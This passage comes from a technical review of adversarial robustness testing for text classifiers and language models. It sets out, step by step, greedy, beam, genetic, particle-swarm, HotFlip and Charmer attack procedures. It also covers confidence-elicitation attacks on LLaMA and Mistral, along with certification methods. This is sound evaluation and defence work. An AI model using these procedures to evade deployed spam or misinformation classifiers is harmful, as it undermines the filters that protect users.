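Sensitivity never reaches zero, because even a recogniser that ignores an edit produces one input. In that case, a word with five possible swaps scores one fifth, or 20%. The 17.5% for swaps in the last row is therefore consistent with no influence. The minimum is lower for additions because a word has many more possible additions than swaps, so values are comparable within a column but not across a row.

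The broader model made the fewest word errors, but BERT withstood the combined attack best when the defence replaced unrecognised words with "a". Pruthi and colleagues conclude that sensitivity generally mattered more than word errors, though they compared only a few versions. Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee robustness either, since one distinct input can change an answer if the recogniser replaces the decisive word.

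Real invariance and rounding look the same in a greedy search, because in both cases every edit leaves confidence unchanged. The logits distinguish them, since they stay identical when an edit has no effect on the classifier's input but differ when rounding has hidden a change in confidence.

### Rounded scores and bare labels

Some services round confidence before returning it. A score rounded to two decimals is 1.00 whenever the margin is above about 5.3, so an edit could lower the margin from 9 to 5.5 without changing the returned score. Recalibration can't recover the difference, because the two rounded scores are identical.

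Other services return only a label, which leaves a greedy search without guidance after the first round. If the classifier's answers vary, as a language model's can, the tester can estimate confidence by repeating the same query many times and taking the share of correct answers. This takes many queries, and the estimate is still coarse. With 20 answers and a true confidence of 0.97, all 20 are correct about 54% of the time, so the text often looks no weaker than one with a confidence of 0.99.

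Many attacks designed for label-only access start from a text that already fools the classifier. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) describes two, SSPAttack and TextHoaxer. Both replace many words until the label changes, then look for a version closer to the original that still fools the classifier. They need only the label, because each step just checks that the answer is still wrong. But the final text may contain more edits than a test allows, and if an attack can't get down to two replacements, some pair it didn't find might still have worked.

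Recent work tries to make such attacks need fewer queries. *PivotAttack* (2026) targets the words that keep a prediction from changing, reversing the usual approach, which it calls "outside-in". *LBA* (2026) treats the problem as sampling from a probability distribution and is designed for small query budgets. It covers six models, including BERT, LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o. Both papers report better results than earlier label-only attacks.

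*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) rewrites whole sentences instead of replacing words. This can expose failures that synonym swaps miss, but it searches a different set of edits, so its success rates don't measure how many failures a test of two typos or two synonyms missed.

### Confidence stated in words

When the classifier is a language model, a tester can also ask it how sure it is, and the answer might guide the search. Formento and colleagues built a greedy attack that does this. The attack first prompts the model for several guesses at the label, 20 for film reviews and news and six for yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. It then uses a second prompt to have the model rate each guess from "Lowest" to "Highest". It converts the ratings to points from 1 to 5, adds up the points for each label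 together with small constants, divides by the total, and uses the result as the measure of confidence.

The attack selects up to five words at random and tries synonyms for each. It keeps a replacement if the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls, and otherwise moves on to the next word. In one film review, replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raised the score for the wrong label from 0.13 to 0.33, and replacing "look" with "heed" raised it to 0.78 and changed the classifier's answer. The result, "a blithely serious heed at young women", is odd English, so a human reader might not be sure of the label either.

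The table compares success rates, in per cent, with those of the two label-only attacks. Each test used 500 texts.

| Model and task | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B, film reviews | 8.43 | 9.73 | 19.73 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, news | 19.41 | 26.71 | 30.74 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, questions | 24.67 | 29.67 | 45.67 |
| Mistral 7B, film reviews | 16.08 | 14.08 | 17.94 |
| Mistral 7B, news | 26.43 | 20.00 | 38.33 |
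| Mistral 7B, questions | 26.23 | 30.99 | 39.26 |

Using stated confidence gave the highest success rate in all six cases. But the attacks also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't show how much stated confidence contributed. A cleaner comparison would run the same search with the same synonyms but ignore the stated confidence.

Using stated confidence also has less of an advantage in query count when failed attacks are included. Successful attacks on film reviews classified by LLaMA took an average of 26 queries with stated confidence and 83 with SSPAttack. Over all attacks, including failures, the average was 22 with stated confidence and 11 with SSPAttack. SSPAttack had the lower overall average in four of the six cases.

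Formento and colleagues support their method by showing that stated confidence is reasonably well calibrated, meaning it roughly matches how often the model is right. Greedy search instead needs confidence to rank the edits to a single text correctly. A model that is right on 89% of reviews and whose stated confidence is always 89% is perfectly calibrated by this measure but gives the search no guidance. The overconfident DeBERTa was badly calibrated, yet its logits still ranked every edit as before.

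In a further test, word replacements succeeded less often against GPT-4o than against the two smaller models, and its stated confidence was more accurate. All three models date from 2024, so the success rates may not hold for current models. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studies attacks on the stated confidence itself. An edit that changes the stated confidence without bringing the model closer to a different answer will mislead the search.

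### Checks to run

A tester who can access the logits should rank edits by the margin calculated directly from them. This avoids the rounding of probabilities near 1 and, with several labels, the effect of temperature on the ranking. In TextAttack, this requires changing the scoring function, because the library converts logits to probabilities before the search compares them. Logits can also tie. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, neighbouring numbers between 4 and 8 are about 0.03 apart, so running the classifier in 32-bit arithmetic during the test is safer.

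If the attack has to use probabilities, the tester should recalibrate the classifier, repeat the attack and check every successful text on the original classifier. A text counts as a failure if either run breaks it, so together they give an upper bound at least as tight as either alone. It also helps to confirm that the mean confidence has moved to a sensible value, because recalibration did not help with the underconfident DeBERTa.

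The tester should also record, in each round, how many edits tie for the lowest confidence and whether they change different words. If the tied edits have different logits, rounding has hidden the difference. If their logits are the same, the tester should compare the inputs the classifier receives after any spelling correction. If those inputs are also identical, the edits have no effect.

When the classifier returns only labels or stated confidence, the tester can't inspect logits. The tester can instead run a second search that picks a random edit in each round, using the same candidate edits and the same number of queries. If the greedy search finds no more failures than the random one, its confidence signal isn't helping.

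## Choosing a wider search

Greedy search misses failures because it keeps only one candidate after each round. Without changing the permitted edits, a tester can widen the search to find more failures or narrow it to save queries. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, sort published attacks by the four parts that TextAttack uses, and note that many attacks differ in only one of them.

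### Four alternatives to greedy search

Word-importance ranking is cheaper than greedy search. It works in two stages:

1. Delete each word in turn, query the classifier, and rank the words by how far confidence falls.
2. Try every permitted edit to the top-ranked word and keep the best one. Then move to the next word, until the label changes or the text reaches the maximum number of edits.

The usual version ranks the words once and never returns to a word. In the earlier example of a missed pair, the test allowed at most two of the edits a, b and c, each to a different word. Only b and c together fooled the classifier. If the words rank in the same order whether they are deleted or edited, this search makes edit a, adds b and stops at a margin of 0.49 without ever trying c.

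Beam search is the most direct way to widen greedy search. It keeps the best b candidates after each round and extends all of them in the next. With a width of two, it handles the example as follows:

1. Score a, b and c, which leave margins of 0.85, 1.73 and 1.99. Keep a and b.
2. Extend a to "a and b" and "a and c", which leave margins of 0.49 and 0.32.
3. Extend b to "b and c", which leaves a margin of −0.62. The attack succeeds.

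This takes seven queries, the same number as exhaustive search, because the example is small. For the film review with 205 possible typos, a beam of width two needs at most 614 queries at order two, compared with 410 for greedy search and 21,116 for exhaustive search.

At order two, a beam of width b tests every pair that includes at least one of the b best single edits. It can miss a failing pair only if both edits rank below the top b.

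Genetic search keeps a population of edited texts and combines them. Yoo and colleagues used this version:

1. Create 60 copies of the text. In each, pick a word at random and apply its best replacement.
2. Stop if the best copy fools the classifier. Otherwise, carry it over to the next generation.
3. Fill the other 59 places with new texts. Each one mixes the words of two parents, chosen at random with a preference for those that score well, and then receives the best replacement for one more random word.
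4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 20 generations.

Mixing two parent texts could combine edit b from one with edit c from the other, even if neither edit looked promising alone. It can also produce a text with more edits than the test allows, so the tester has to check every new text against the rules. Yoo and colleagues added this check because the original programs for genetic and particle swarm search lacked one.

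Particle swarm search also uses a population. In each round, it generates every permitted replacement in each member and picks one of the resulting texts at random. It then mixes the member with that member's best version so far and with the best version found by the whole population. It takes much more computation than genetic search because it scores replacements for every word, while genetic search tries replacements for one word per member.

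The table shows how the number of queries grows when a search may replace every word. In it, n is the number of words, k the number of replacements per word, b the beam width, p the population and g the number of generations. The last two columns give approximate maximum counts for k = 10, p = 60 and g = 20.

| Search | Growth | 20 words | 150 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ranking | n × k | 221 | 1,651 |
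| Greedy | n² × k | 2,101 | 113,251 |
| Beam, width 8 | b × n² × k | 15,401 | 895,501 |
| Genetic | g × p × k | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × n × k | 240,000 | 1,800,000 |

At a fixed order, the compute needed for beam search grows only in proportion to the text length n, as it does for greedy search. Genetic search uses the same amount of compute regardless of length, so it leaves most combinations untried on long texts.

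### The 2020 benchmark

Yoo and colleagues compared these searches on identical edit sets. They attacked BERT and an LSTM. The LSTM is the same kind of network as the BiLSTMs in the 2019 tests. They attacked both models on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 short film reviews, and BERT also on 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset used to test whether one sentence follows from another.

Substitutes came from WordNet, HowNet (a database of word meanings), or a word's nearest neighbours among vectors adjusted to place synonyms close together. A substitute had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and automatic similarity measures had to reach 0.9. The searches could replace each word only once, but had no limit on the number of words replaced or queries made.

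This design gives 15 combinations of classifier, texts and substitutes. The table shows the results for BERT with substitutes from word vectors. Success rates are in per cent, and query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Search | Yelp, success | Yelp, queries | Film reviews, success | Film reviews, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7 | 189 | 17.0 | 29 |
| Greedy | 39.5 | 810 | 20.6 | 35 |
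| Beam, width 4 | 42.0 | 2,857 | 21.4 | 95 |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7 | 5,546 | 21.8 | 175 |
| Genetic | 37.6 | 5,098 | 21.8 | 516 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2 | 20,279 | 21.8 | 2,413 |

For at least 7.7% of the Yelp reviews tested, particle swarm search found a failure that greedy search missed. On short film reviews, the best searches beat greedy search by only 1.2 percentage points, or six reviews out of 500.

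The gap can be larger on short texts. With WordNet substitutes on the same film reviews, greedy search succeeded on 59.4% and a beam of width eight on 65.8%. The word-vector rules probably left few substitutes to combine, since successful greedy attacks under those rules averaged only 35 queries, compared with 69 for WordNet.

Genetic search did worse than greedy search on Yelp and used six times as many queries. Across all 15 combinations, genetic search used more queries than the wider beam in 11 and succeeded more often in only one. Particle swarm search beat the wider beam by an average of 1.2 points, but used 6.3 times as many queries even after Yoo and colleagues left out one extreme case.

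A limit of two or three edits would probably hurt particle swarm search and ranking by deletion more than it would hurt the wider beam. On the Yelp reviews where every search succeeded, particle swarm search replaced 6.6% of the words on average and ranking by deletion replaced 6.9%, while greedy search replaced 3.4% and the wider beam 3.2%. In a review of average length (157 words), that is about ten or eleven words for the first two searches and five for the others.

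These results support a beam of width eight as the default for short texts, since 175 or 303 queries per successful attack is practical in most tests. For long texts, Yoo and colleagues recommend importance ranking when time is short and beam or particle swarm search otherwise. Ranking makes sense for someone who needs thousands of adversarial examples to train on, but it is a poor basis for a robustness score because it found 13.5 points fewer failures than particle swarm search on the Yelp reviews.

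A tester who can't run a wide search on every long text can run one on a smaller random sample. This increases the sampling error, but that error is easy to calculate, whereas the tester can't tell from a ranking attack's score how many failures it missed.

### When the edit set changes too

New attacks often combine a new search method with new permitted edits. Yoo and colleagues warn that comparing such an attack with an older one can't show which change raised the success rate. One of their examples is TextFooler, whose developers compared it with an earlier genetic attack that filtered its substitutes by a different rule. Another paper claimed that its sampling method beat the same genetic attack, but the method had dropped the constraints meant to preserve meaning.

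In the benchmark, greedy search against BERT on film reviews had a success rate of 20.6% with an edit set built from word vectors, 59.4% with one from WordNet and 78.6% with one from HowNet. Replacing greedy search with the best alternative, while keeping the edit set fixed, raised the success rate by at most 11.7 points across the 15 combinations.

The warning also applies to Charmer, the greedy character attack from Abad Rocamora and colleagues. It narrows down the positions before it tries different characters:

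1. Put a space in place of each character and in each gap between characters, one at a time, and query the classifier. Where the text already has a space, delete it.
2. Keep the 20 positions where this lowers the margin most.
3. Try every character from the dataset's alphabet, and deletion, at those positions. Keep the edit that leaves the lowest margin.
4. Repeat until the label changes or the text has ten edits (20 for news).

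Preselection saves most of the queries. The film reviews average 214 positions, with 56 options at each, so a full round takes about 12,000 queries. With preselection, it takes about 1,330. A faster version, Charmer-Fast, keeps only one position and uses about 270 queries.

The next table compares both versions with the rerun of the 2019 attack on BERT. Each cell gives the success rate in per cent and the average time per text in seconds. The last three tasks involve pairs of sentences.

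| Task | 2019 attack | Charmer | Charmer-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.94 / 4.86 | 100 / 1.27 | 100 / 0.34 |
| News topics | 90.02 / 49.47 | 98.51 / 8.74 | 95.86 / 3.12 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 17.70 / 7.22 | 97.68 / 9.19 | 94.69 / 1.33 |
| Does one sentence follow from the other? (RTE) | 62.19 / 8.45 | 97.01 / 2.50 | 89.55 / 0.29 |
| Follows, contradicts or neither? (MNLI) | 57.62 / 4.48 | 100 / 1.45 | 100 / 0.21 |

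Charmer succeeded more often on all five tasks and was faster on four. Both searches keep a single candidate per round, and Charmer skips most positions, so its search is no wider than the 2019 one. Much of its advantage must come from its larger edit set, because the five limits described earlier did not apply in these runs. Its most common edits insert punctuation marks, which the 2019 rules forbid.

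Charmer and Charmer-Fast make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in how many positions they keep. Keeping more positions raised attack success by 7.5 points on RTE and 2.7 points on news, but did not raise it on film reviews or MNLI.

The earlier test of Charmer's limits changed the edit set instead and kept the search the same. Allowing characters other than lower-case English letters raised Charmer's success rate against robust encodings from 0.96% to 98.09%. A paper that introduced a new search and dropped this limit at the same time could have credited the search with the 97-point gain.

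### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks with wider searches often have the same problem. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) tested a genetic attack called GAversary on short film reviews. It reduced BERT's accuracy from 84.24% to 19.51%, while two established attacks, BAE and A2T, left it at 36.49% and 59.76%. But GAversary sets no limits on part of speech or similarity, and in one review it replaced "the" with "per". It also replaced 21% of the words, compared with 14% for BAE and 12% for A2T, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the 17-point lead over BAE came from the genetic search.

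*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses beam search to replace words with a language model's suggestions or delete them. The paper's summary gives a success rate above 99%, but on rumour detection the attack succeeded 80% of the time against BERT and 87% against RoBERTa. An earlier attack, BERT-ATTACK, reached 44% and 41% on the same task.

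Human raters judged that only 7% of a sample of BeamAttack's texts kept their original meaning, while 63% changed in meaning and 30% were nonsensical. The sample came from one dataset, and nearly all of it targeted RoBERTa, so more texts may have kept their meaning on the other tasks. Fazla and colleagues suspect that unsuitable replacements caused the changes in meaning and that deletions caused much of the nonsense. A success rate that includes such texts is a poor measure of robustness, even if the search is good.

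Two studies of other tasks compared greedy search with wider searches more directly. In *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, Si and Zhang (2026) attacked systems that infer a short program from a few examples of its input and output. On two groups of 30 tasks where the attack had to corrupt two examples to succeed, greedy search succeeded on none, while exhaustive search over a limited list of changes and beam search of width 32 each succeeded on all 60.

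The first change appeared harmless until the attack added the second, so greedy search had no useful score to follow. The beam found every failure, but the tasks appear to have offered only 18 or 21 single changes, so a beam of width 32 could keep them all and then try every pair. The experiment shows that greedy search can miss every failure in a test, but not that a narrow beam would have found them.

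*Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) attacked explanations of a classifier's answers instead of the answers. With one measure of similarity between explanations, greedy search found no successful attacks at two thresholds, while genetic search succeeded on 6% of texts at one and 29% at the other.

For classifiers built from large language models, recent work has concentrated on reducing the number of queries the search needs. Belde and colleagues tested ways to avoid deleting every word in turn. Their best method first removes whole sentences to find the most influential one, then looks for influential words inside it. On long film reviews, this cut the average number of queries against DistilBERT from 425 to 362, while the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 98%.

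The savings were smaller on a Llama 3 classifier. Ranking by deletion took 430 queries and succeeded on 98% of reviews, while the sentence method took between 436 and 459 and succeeded on 97%. The variant that used the fewest queries took 415 and succeeded on 98%, but against GPT-2 it succeeded on only 69% of reviews, compared with 90% for ranking by deletion. A search that saves queries on one classifier may therefore make another look more robust than it is.

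Abad Rocamora and colleagues used only Charmer-Fast on Llama 2, and narrowed its search further by first choosing the most influential word pieces, because each query took so much computation. The narrowed attack still succeeded on 95.47% of film reviews, 93.51% of QNLI pairs and 97.10% of RTE pairs. The success rate against BERT on film reviews was 100%, but the difference doesn't show that Llama 2 is more robust, because the search against BERT considered more positions.

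In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of giving an attacker more compute. They turned Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models of many sizes, up to about 14 billion parameters, into classifiers for tasks such as spam detection. One attack added ten tokens to the end of the text and improved them over up to 128 rounds, using the model's gradients to choose promising changes. Another used beam search with a width of seven to build a longer ending.

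Success rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation, including against models trained to resist the attack. Adding text to the end is a different kind of edit from typos or synonyms, so the rates don't carry over. The result is still a good reason to publish attack accuracy at several budgets, because one score doesn't show whether more searching would lower it.

### When to stop searching

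A tester can widen the search in stages:

1. Fix the texts, permitted edits, order and score. Rank edits by margin if the classifier returns logits.
2. Run greedy search and set aside every text it breaks. A wider search can't change the result for those texts.
3. Run beam search on the survivors with widths of 2, 4, 8 and so on. Set aside the texts that each search breaks.
4. Once two doublings in a row lower attack accuracy by less than a chosen amount, such as half a point, try restarts. Begin each one from a random first edit that the beam didn't keep, or run a genetic or particle swarm search with several random seeds.
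5. If the restarts break more texts than the chosen amount allows, increase the width and the number of restarts again. If the search has a cap on queries, double the cap and check whether more texts fail.
6. Report the accuracy after each stage, with the total number of queries, including those spent on texts that survived.

Setting aside texts that are already broken saves queries and prevents a wider beam from raising the robustness score. At order three or higher, a wider beam can miss a failure that a narrower one finds, because its extra candidates can push out, in the second round, the candidate that would have succeeded in the third. If a text counts as broken when any search breaks it, the score can only fall or stay level as searches are added.

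The half-point threshold suits a test of at least a few hundred texts. With 200 texts, half a point is one text, so the tester should continue until two doublings break no additional texts. If the next doubling would take about as much computation as exhaustive search, the tester should run exhaustive search instead. For the review with 205 typos, this happens at order two with a width of about 100.

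A score that has stopped falling is still only an upper bound. Suppose just one pair of typos fools the classifier on that review, and they rank 40th and 50th when tried alone. The tester could double the beam width five times, from 1 to 32, and see no change, although a beam of width 64 would find the pair. If the tester stopped at width 8 and then tried ten restarts from different random typos, the restarts would have only about a 10% chance of finding it.

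On the Yelp benchmark, doubling the beam from four to eight raised attack success by only 0.7 points, but particle swarm search raised it by another 4.5. The small gain from the wider beam did not mean that a different search would also gain little. Singh and colleagues saw no improvement in their genetic attack after 20 generations, but that was a limit of one search with one set of settings.

A wider beam also helps little when rounding hides the differences between edits, because the extra candidates are then mostly arbitrary. The score may level off long before the search has found the failures.

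## Checking a score with exhaustive search and certificates

A wider search can lower attack accuracy, but it can't show how far the result is from robust accuracy. Exhaustive search gives the exact robust accuracy when the edit set is small enough. For larger sets, a certificate (a proof that no allowed edit changes the classifier's answer) gives a lower bound on it. A few studies have applied these methods to the same classifiers as an attack, so their results show how much the attack missed.

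### Gaps measured by exhaustive search

Huang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks in four ways, then tested each with exhaustive search and an attack called HotFlip. Ordinary training used only the original texts. The second method added randomly edited texts, and the third, adversarial training, added texts edited by HotFlip. The fourth, verifiable training, rewarded the network for being easy to certify.

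The tests allowed up to three keyboard typos or three synonyms in a film review, and up to two typos in a news text. The table gives accuracy in per cent. A text is breakable if the network labels it correctly but some allowed edit changes the network's answer. The last column gives the approximate share of breakable texts that HotFlip failed to break.

| Texts and edits | Training | Unedited | HotFlip | Exhaustive | Missed by HotFlip |
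|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, typos | Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 | 38 |
| | Random edits | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 | 36 |
| | Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 | 92 |
| | Verifiable | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 0 |
| Film reviews, synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 | 10 |
| | Random edits | 85.4 | 72.7 | 71.6 | 8 |
| | Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 | 21 |
| | Verifiable | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.5 | 13 |
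| News, typos | Ordinary | 89.5 | 75.4 | 65.1 | 42 |
| | Random edits | 88.4 | 77.5 | 72.0 | 34 |
| | Adversarial | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.6 | 44 |
| | Verifiable | 87.6 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 0 |

The adversarially trained film-review network has the largest gap between its HotFlip and exhaustive-search scores, at 49.1 points. Under HotFlip it looks slightly more robust to typos than the network trained for verification (74.9% against 73.1%), but under exhaustive search it scores 47 points lower than that network. Training on HotFlip's edits probably made it resistant to those edits but left it vulnerable to others. A defence should therefore be tested with an attack that was not used in its training.

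The accuracy gaps are much smaller for synonyms than for typos, at 2.2 points or less. Huang and colleagues connect this to the size of the edit set, which is far larger for typos. But an attack can be weak even when the gap is small. Few reviews were breakable with synonyms, and HotFlip missed between 8% and 21% of those that were. When the tests allowed more synonyms per review, accuracy under HotFlip levelled off while exhaustive search kept finding new failures.

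### HotFlip's gradient estimate

These gaps don't measure the harm done by greedy choice alone, because HotFlip estimates the effect of each edit instead of querying it. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, designed the attack for a tester who has full access to the network. It works as follows:

1. Represent each character as a list of numbers, one for each letter of the alphabet, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for all the others.
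2. Run the classifier once, then run one backward pass to compute the gradient. This gives a slope for every letter at every position: the rate at which the classifier's error would rise if that letter's number increased.
3. Estimate the effect of replacing one letter with another as the new letter's slope minus the old letter's slope.
4. Make the replacement with the highest estimate. Then repeat from step 2 on the edited text, or keep several candidates in a beam.

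If the slope for "r" at some position is 0.8 and the slope for the "e" already there is 0.3, replacing the "e" with "r" should raise the error by an estimated 0.5. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for every possible replacement in the text. A greedy HotFlip search for three typos therefore needs three forward and three backward passes, plus one query to check the result. The query-based search described earlier needs up to 613 queries on the longest film review.

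HotFlip's estimates can be badly wrong, like the gradient estimates that Lei and colleagues tested, because replacing a letter is not a small change. Many networks contain units that output zero until their input rises above zero. Suppose such a unit counts as evidence for the wrong label and its input is −0.5 for the original text. Small changes leave its output at zero, so its slope is zero, and HotFlip predicts that no edit will have any effect through it. But a typo that raises the input by 2.0 would raise the output to 1.5, which may be enough to change the label.

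As a result, HotFlip can miss failures that need only one edit. It missed two that exhaustive search found, where a network's prediction reversed after "seen" was changed to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" and after "your" was changed to "tour" in "choose your reaction". A greedy search that queries every permitted edit would have found both in its first round, so it would probably leave smaller gaps than those in the table. Huang and colleagues didn't run one, so the size of the difference is unknown.

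Ebrahimi and colleagues compared greedy and beam search on a news classifier, using the same gradient estimates for both. Beam search succeeded more often, especially when only high-confidence errors counted. They also trained a network on HotFlip's edits, which cut the beam attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. To save time, they trained with a weaker attack that made all its replacements at once after a single backward pass. They give this as the main reason the trained network still failed so often against beam search.

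### Exact scores from typo encodings

Huang and colleagues could search exhaustively because they allowed only one replacement per character. Jones and colleagues allow a typo in every word and still calculate robust accuracy almost exactly. They do it by limiting how many different inputs can reach the classifier:

1. Take the 100,000 most frequent English words and sort them into groups, mostly of words that share a possible typo.
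2. Let the most frequent word in each group stand for the whole group.
3. Before classifying a text, replace every word with the word that stands for its group. Treat a misspelling as the most frequent word it could have come from, and replace strings that match nothing with a neutral marker.
4. Train BERT on texts converted in this way.

For instance, the misspelling "aet" could come from "at" or "abet", and the method treats it as "at" because "at" is more common. An attacker can therefore use this typo to change how the system reads "abet", but not how it reads "at".

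The tester lists the group words that each word in a text and its typos can produce. If three words in a review can each produce two group words and every other word only one, 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 queries cover every permitted version. With the better of two grouping methods, 66% of film reviews had a single possible input, so each needed only one query. For the sentence-pair task RTE, the share was 25%. Jones and colleagues counted texts with more than 10,000 possible inputs as failures without testing them, but these made up only 0.009% of the total.

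Averaged over six tasks, this system was 76.1% accurate on unedited texts, 73.4% under a beam search of width five and 71.3% under exhaustive search. The beam search overstated robustness by 2.1 points on average, and by 1.4 to 2.9 points on individual tasks. Because exhaustive search lowered average accuracy by only 4.8 points, the beam search missed about 44% of the possible drop.

Part of that shortfall comes from the limited set of edits rather than the search, because the beam search tried only four random typos for each short word and only deletions for longer ones. Searching the full list of edits would have tested the beam more fairly.

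This system has so few possible inputs that the tester can also calculate the exact figure for any limit on the number of edited words. On each of the six tasks, the best attack on four words did as much damage as an attack on every word. High-order attacks may therefore add little for this system, though an ordinary classifier has no such limit on the number of possible inputs.

The encodings lower accuracy on unedited texts, which was 86.2% for plain BERT, but the system classified 80.7% of film reviews correctly under any combination of typos with one in every word. The best word-recognition defence from 2019 scored 75.0% when the attacker could make only one typo per review. Both figures come from exhaustive searches, so the comparison doesn't depend on the strength of an attack.

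### Interval bounds

Most classifiers accept far too many different inputs for exhaustive search. A certificate sets limits on what the network can output for any of them, without testing each one. Huang and colleagues used interval bound propagation, which calculates a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, from the first layer to the last.

1. Turn the original text, and each version with one edit, into vectors. Draw a region that contains all these points.
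2. For an order of δ, move each edited point δ times as far from the original. The enlarged region contains every text with up to δ edits at different positions.
3. Run the first layer on each corner of the region, and record the lowest and highest value of each unit.
4. For each later layer, calculate the lowest and highest output that the previous layer's limits permit.
5. Subtract the highest possible logit of every other label from the lowest possible logit of the correct one. If every result is above zero, no allowed edit can change the answer.

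Step 2 works because edits at different positions add up at the input. If one typo moves the text's vector x by d₁ and another moves it by d₂, making both typos gives x + d₁ + d₂. This is the midpoint between x + 2d₁ and x + 2d₂, so it lies inside the enlarged region.

The limits always contain the true values but are often too wide, because the calculation treats units as independent when they aren't. Suppose the correct label's logit is 2a − b, where a lies between 1 and 3 and b always equals a − 1. The logit is then a + 1, which lies between 2 and 4. The interval method ignores the link between a and b and uses only their separate limits, with b between 0 and 2, which gives a range of 0 to 6. If the other label's logit is fixed at 1, the true margin is always at least 1, but the method calculates a lowest margin of −1 and gives no certificate.

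A text without a certificate may still be robust. Errors in the limits build up from layer to layer, and Huang and colleagues found the limits too loose to be much use on ordinarily trained networks. This is partly because the vectors for a word's synonyms can be far apart, which makes the starting region large. Using word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together let them certify up to 33.2% more reviews.

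Training for the certificate was the more effective remedy. Verifiable training calculates the worst logits that the limits permit and adds the resulting error to the ordinary training error. With up to three typos allowed, the network trained this way scored 73.1% under both HotFlip and exhaustive search. Compared with ordinary training, verifiable training lowered accuracy on unedited text by 5.6 points for reviews and 1.9 points for news.

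To compute the certificate, the network's first layer has to process every single-edit version of the text. This is practical with the few hundred keyboard typos that Huang and colleagues allow but slow with tens of thousands of edits. After that, the certificate needs only two passes through the rest of the network, at any order. The method also requires every version to have the same length, so at order two or higher it doesn't cover added or dropped characters.

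### The Lipschitz method

Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) certify classifiers against insertions, deletions and replacements with a single run on the original text. They calculate a Lipschitz constant G, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of Levenshtein distance. If the margin is m, no text within distance m/G, rounded down, can get a different label.

They find G by working out how much each layer can magnify a change:

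1. One character edit changes the sequence of character vectors by a limited amount. The limit is the length of the longest vector or the greatest distance between any two, whichever is larger.
2. A convolutional layer reads overlapping windows, so a change to one character reaches several outputs. Adding up the sizes of the layer's weights over the positions in a window limits the total effect.
3. The activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, never enlarges a difference.
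4. The last layer contributes the difference between its weights for the two labels under comparison.
5. Multiplying these limits gives G.

Suppose the limits are 1.5 for the character vectors, 2.0 for one convolutional layer and 0.5 for the last layer, so G is 1.5. A text with a margin of 4.0 keeps a margin of at least 1.0 after any two edits. Three edits could in principle take it to −0.5, so the certificate covers two edits.

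Abad Rocamora and colleagues compare sequences of different lengths inside the network using the ERP distance, which extends Levenshtein distance to sequences of vectors. The distance increases with the size of each inserted or deleted vector and with how far each replaced vector is from its replacement.

Multiplying the limits assumes that one edit does the most damage possible in every layer at once, so G is usually much too high. For networks with ordinary training on film reviews, G was between 129 and 2,850, depending on how vector size was measured, and the method certified no reviews. Dividing each layer's output by its own limit keeps G at 1 or below. This made the networks certifiable, but in a validation test, accuracy on unedited reviews fell from between 86% and 89% to between 63% and 67%. Giving every review the same label would have scored 55.7%.

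The next table compares the certificates with Charmer, the greedy character attack described earlier, and with exhaustive search. All figures are percentages. For each collection, the table shows the version of the network with the highest certified accuracy at two edits.

| Texts | Unedited | One edit: Charmer | Exhaustive | Interval | Lipschitz | Two edits: Charmer | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
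| News topics | 74.80 | 62.20 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 46.47 | 13.93 |
| Short film reviews | 69.69 | 45.26 | 45.22 | 19.00 | 18.69 | 26.11 | 1.83 |
| Fake news | 98.00 | 92.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 91.33 | 79.33 | 75.33 |
| Long film reviews | 69.57 | 61.17 | 61.00 | 47.30 | 28.73 | 52.20 | 6.80 |

At one edit, Charmer came within 0.17 points of the exact figure on every network tested. This is much better than HotFlip's result, but a one-edit test does not measure how well a greedy search combines edits. Charmer can miss a one-edit failure only because it skips most positions in the text, which evidently did little harm here.

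At two edits, exhaustive search took too long and the interval method didn't apply, so robust accuracy on news is known only to lie between the Lipschitz certificate's lower bound of 13.93% and the attack's upper bound of 46.47%. The one-edit results suggest that the lower bound is looser, since the certificate was 23 points below the exact accuracy and the attack's estimate was 0.13 points above it. But the attack may overestimate robust accuracy by more at two edits, and the data don't show how much more.

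For fake news, the same two methods place robust accuracy between 75.33% and 79.33%, a range narrow enough to be useful. The estimate uses only 50 articles because exhaustive search took so long on these texts. All the networks for this collection were at least 98% accurate on unedited articles, so this task was easier than the others.

The method's main advantage is speed. It certified a news text in 0.0097 seconds, while Charmer took 7 seconds and exhaustive search took 29 seconds at one edit. The interval method took 32 seconds, longer than the exhaustive search it was meant to replace, because it had to process almost as much of the network for every edited version.

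### Why ordinary transformers are harder to certify

Both methods above depend on small convolutional networks, but BERT and most current language models are transformers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give three reasons why their certificate doesn't extend to transformers.

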